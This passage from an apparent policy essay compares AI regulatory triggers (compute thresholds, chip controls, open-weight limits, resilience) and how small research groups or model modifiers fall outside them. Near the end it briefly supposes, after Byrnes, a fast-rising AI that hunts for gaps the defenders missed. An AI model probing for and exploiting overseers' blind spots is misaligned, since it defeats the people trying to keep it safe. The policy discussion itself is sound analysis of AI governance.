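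The ten researchers' eight H100s, running at full speed, would need 40 years to reach the EU's compute threshold and 400 years to reach the American one. With a method a hundred times as efficient, they could match an ordinary run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a year and still fall below both thresholds, which count operations rather than results. The group would also fall far below the limits on revenue, spending and chips. A test could identify the model as capable enough to regulate, and the Commission could then designate it, but somebody would first have to tell officials that the model existed. A rule on weights would apply if the researchers published the model, but not if they published only a paper and their code, which might be enough for others to train their own. Downstream checks would be the main obstacle to misuse.

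In the EU, a group that modifies a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that would take eight H100s nearly eight years, and most changes need far less. The American laws apply to whoever did the original training, since a frontier developer must itself have used the required compute. A few people with one server would also fall below the limits on revenue, spending or chips. The original developer's tests may reveal little about the modified version, so somebody would have to test it again. Restrictions on publishing weights come too late for the copy the group already has, but could stop it from sharing the new version. Any attack by the group will face the same downstream defences as an attack by anyone else.

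The large lab meets every condition, at least for some of its models. If the ten researchers' and the modifiers' models were neither published nor tested, only the downstream checks would apply to them. Lowering the thresholds enough to include these groups would also bring in thousands of harmless ones. A limit of eight H100s, for example, would cover many university departments. New York, by contrast, exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

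### Four positions on where danger will appear

People who prefer different triggers often disagree about where a dangerous capability will first appear and how quickly it will spread.

Belfield wants regulators to watch the few largest developers, and legislators in California, New York and Illinois have mostly taken that approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety plans. Focusing on the largest developers assumes that a large lab will reach a given capability first, and that other groups will take long enough to catch up for officials to act on what they learn. In 2026, open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, which leaves enough time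 for a warning but not for much legislation.

Supporters of chip controls, such as Kryś and colleagues, also expect the largest computers to produce the most advanced models, but they differ on what limits the spread of those models. Chip controls work well if later groups need large clusters to train or use a dangerous model, and badly if a few rented servers will do. Barnett's finding that small experiments produced many important methods is also a problem for chip controls, though a smaller one if only large computers can exploit those methods.

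Asawa and Gonzalez describe advocates of tight control over frontier models, who would restrict open weights. Kembery is more cautious but also looks for ways to govern access to models and protect information about them. Both approaches assume that the danger starts in a well-equipped lab and spreads mainly through publication. If other developers would soon train an equivalent model anyway, restrictions bring only a short delay. The delay is longer if few groups can train one and all of them, including those in China, agree to hold back.

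Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should assume that AI will spread. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe it as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations take time to change how they work and safety rules add further delay. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to benefit much from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, since concentrated power and inequality would then be among the main dangers.

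Their position depends more on how slowly a capability does harm than on where it first appears. Slow harm is plausible in hospitals, which have to test a new tool before they trust it, but criminals don't have to wait. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within about three months in 2026, much faster than electrification spread. But those attacks exploited old weaknesses, so ordinary resilience would have stopped many of them.

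If Byrnes is right, a dangerous AI could first appear almost anywhere and become superintelligent within two years, and all four positions face serious problems. He doubts that watching data centres would help much. Resilience measures would have very little time to work, and the AI could look for whatever the defenders had forgotten.

Without such a sudden change, the positions are easier to combine than their supporters' disagreements suggest. Kryś and colleagues support export controls and also want more research on resilience. A large lab's warning is most useful to people who can fix their systems before other groups catch up. California's law handles such warnings imperfectly. A lab that discovers a dangerous ability just after filing its quarterly summary could wait three months to report it, unless it has caused a critical incident. The summaries are also confidential, and the state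 must limit access to people with a specific need to know. A hospital that needs to update its software might learn about the danger only when the model is released.
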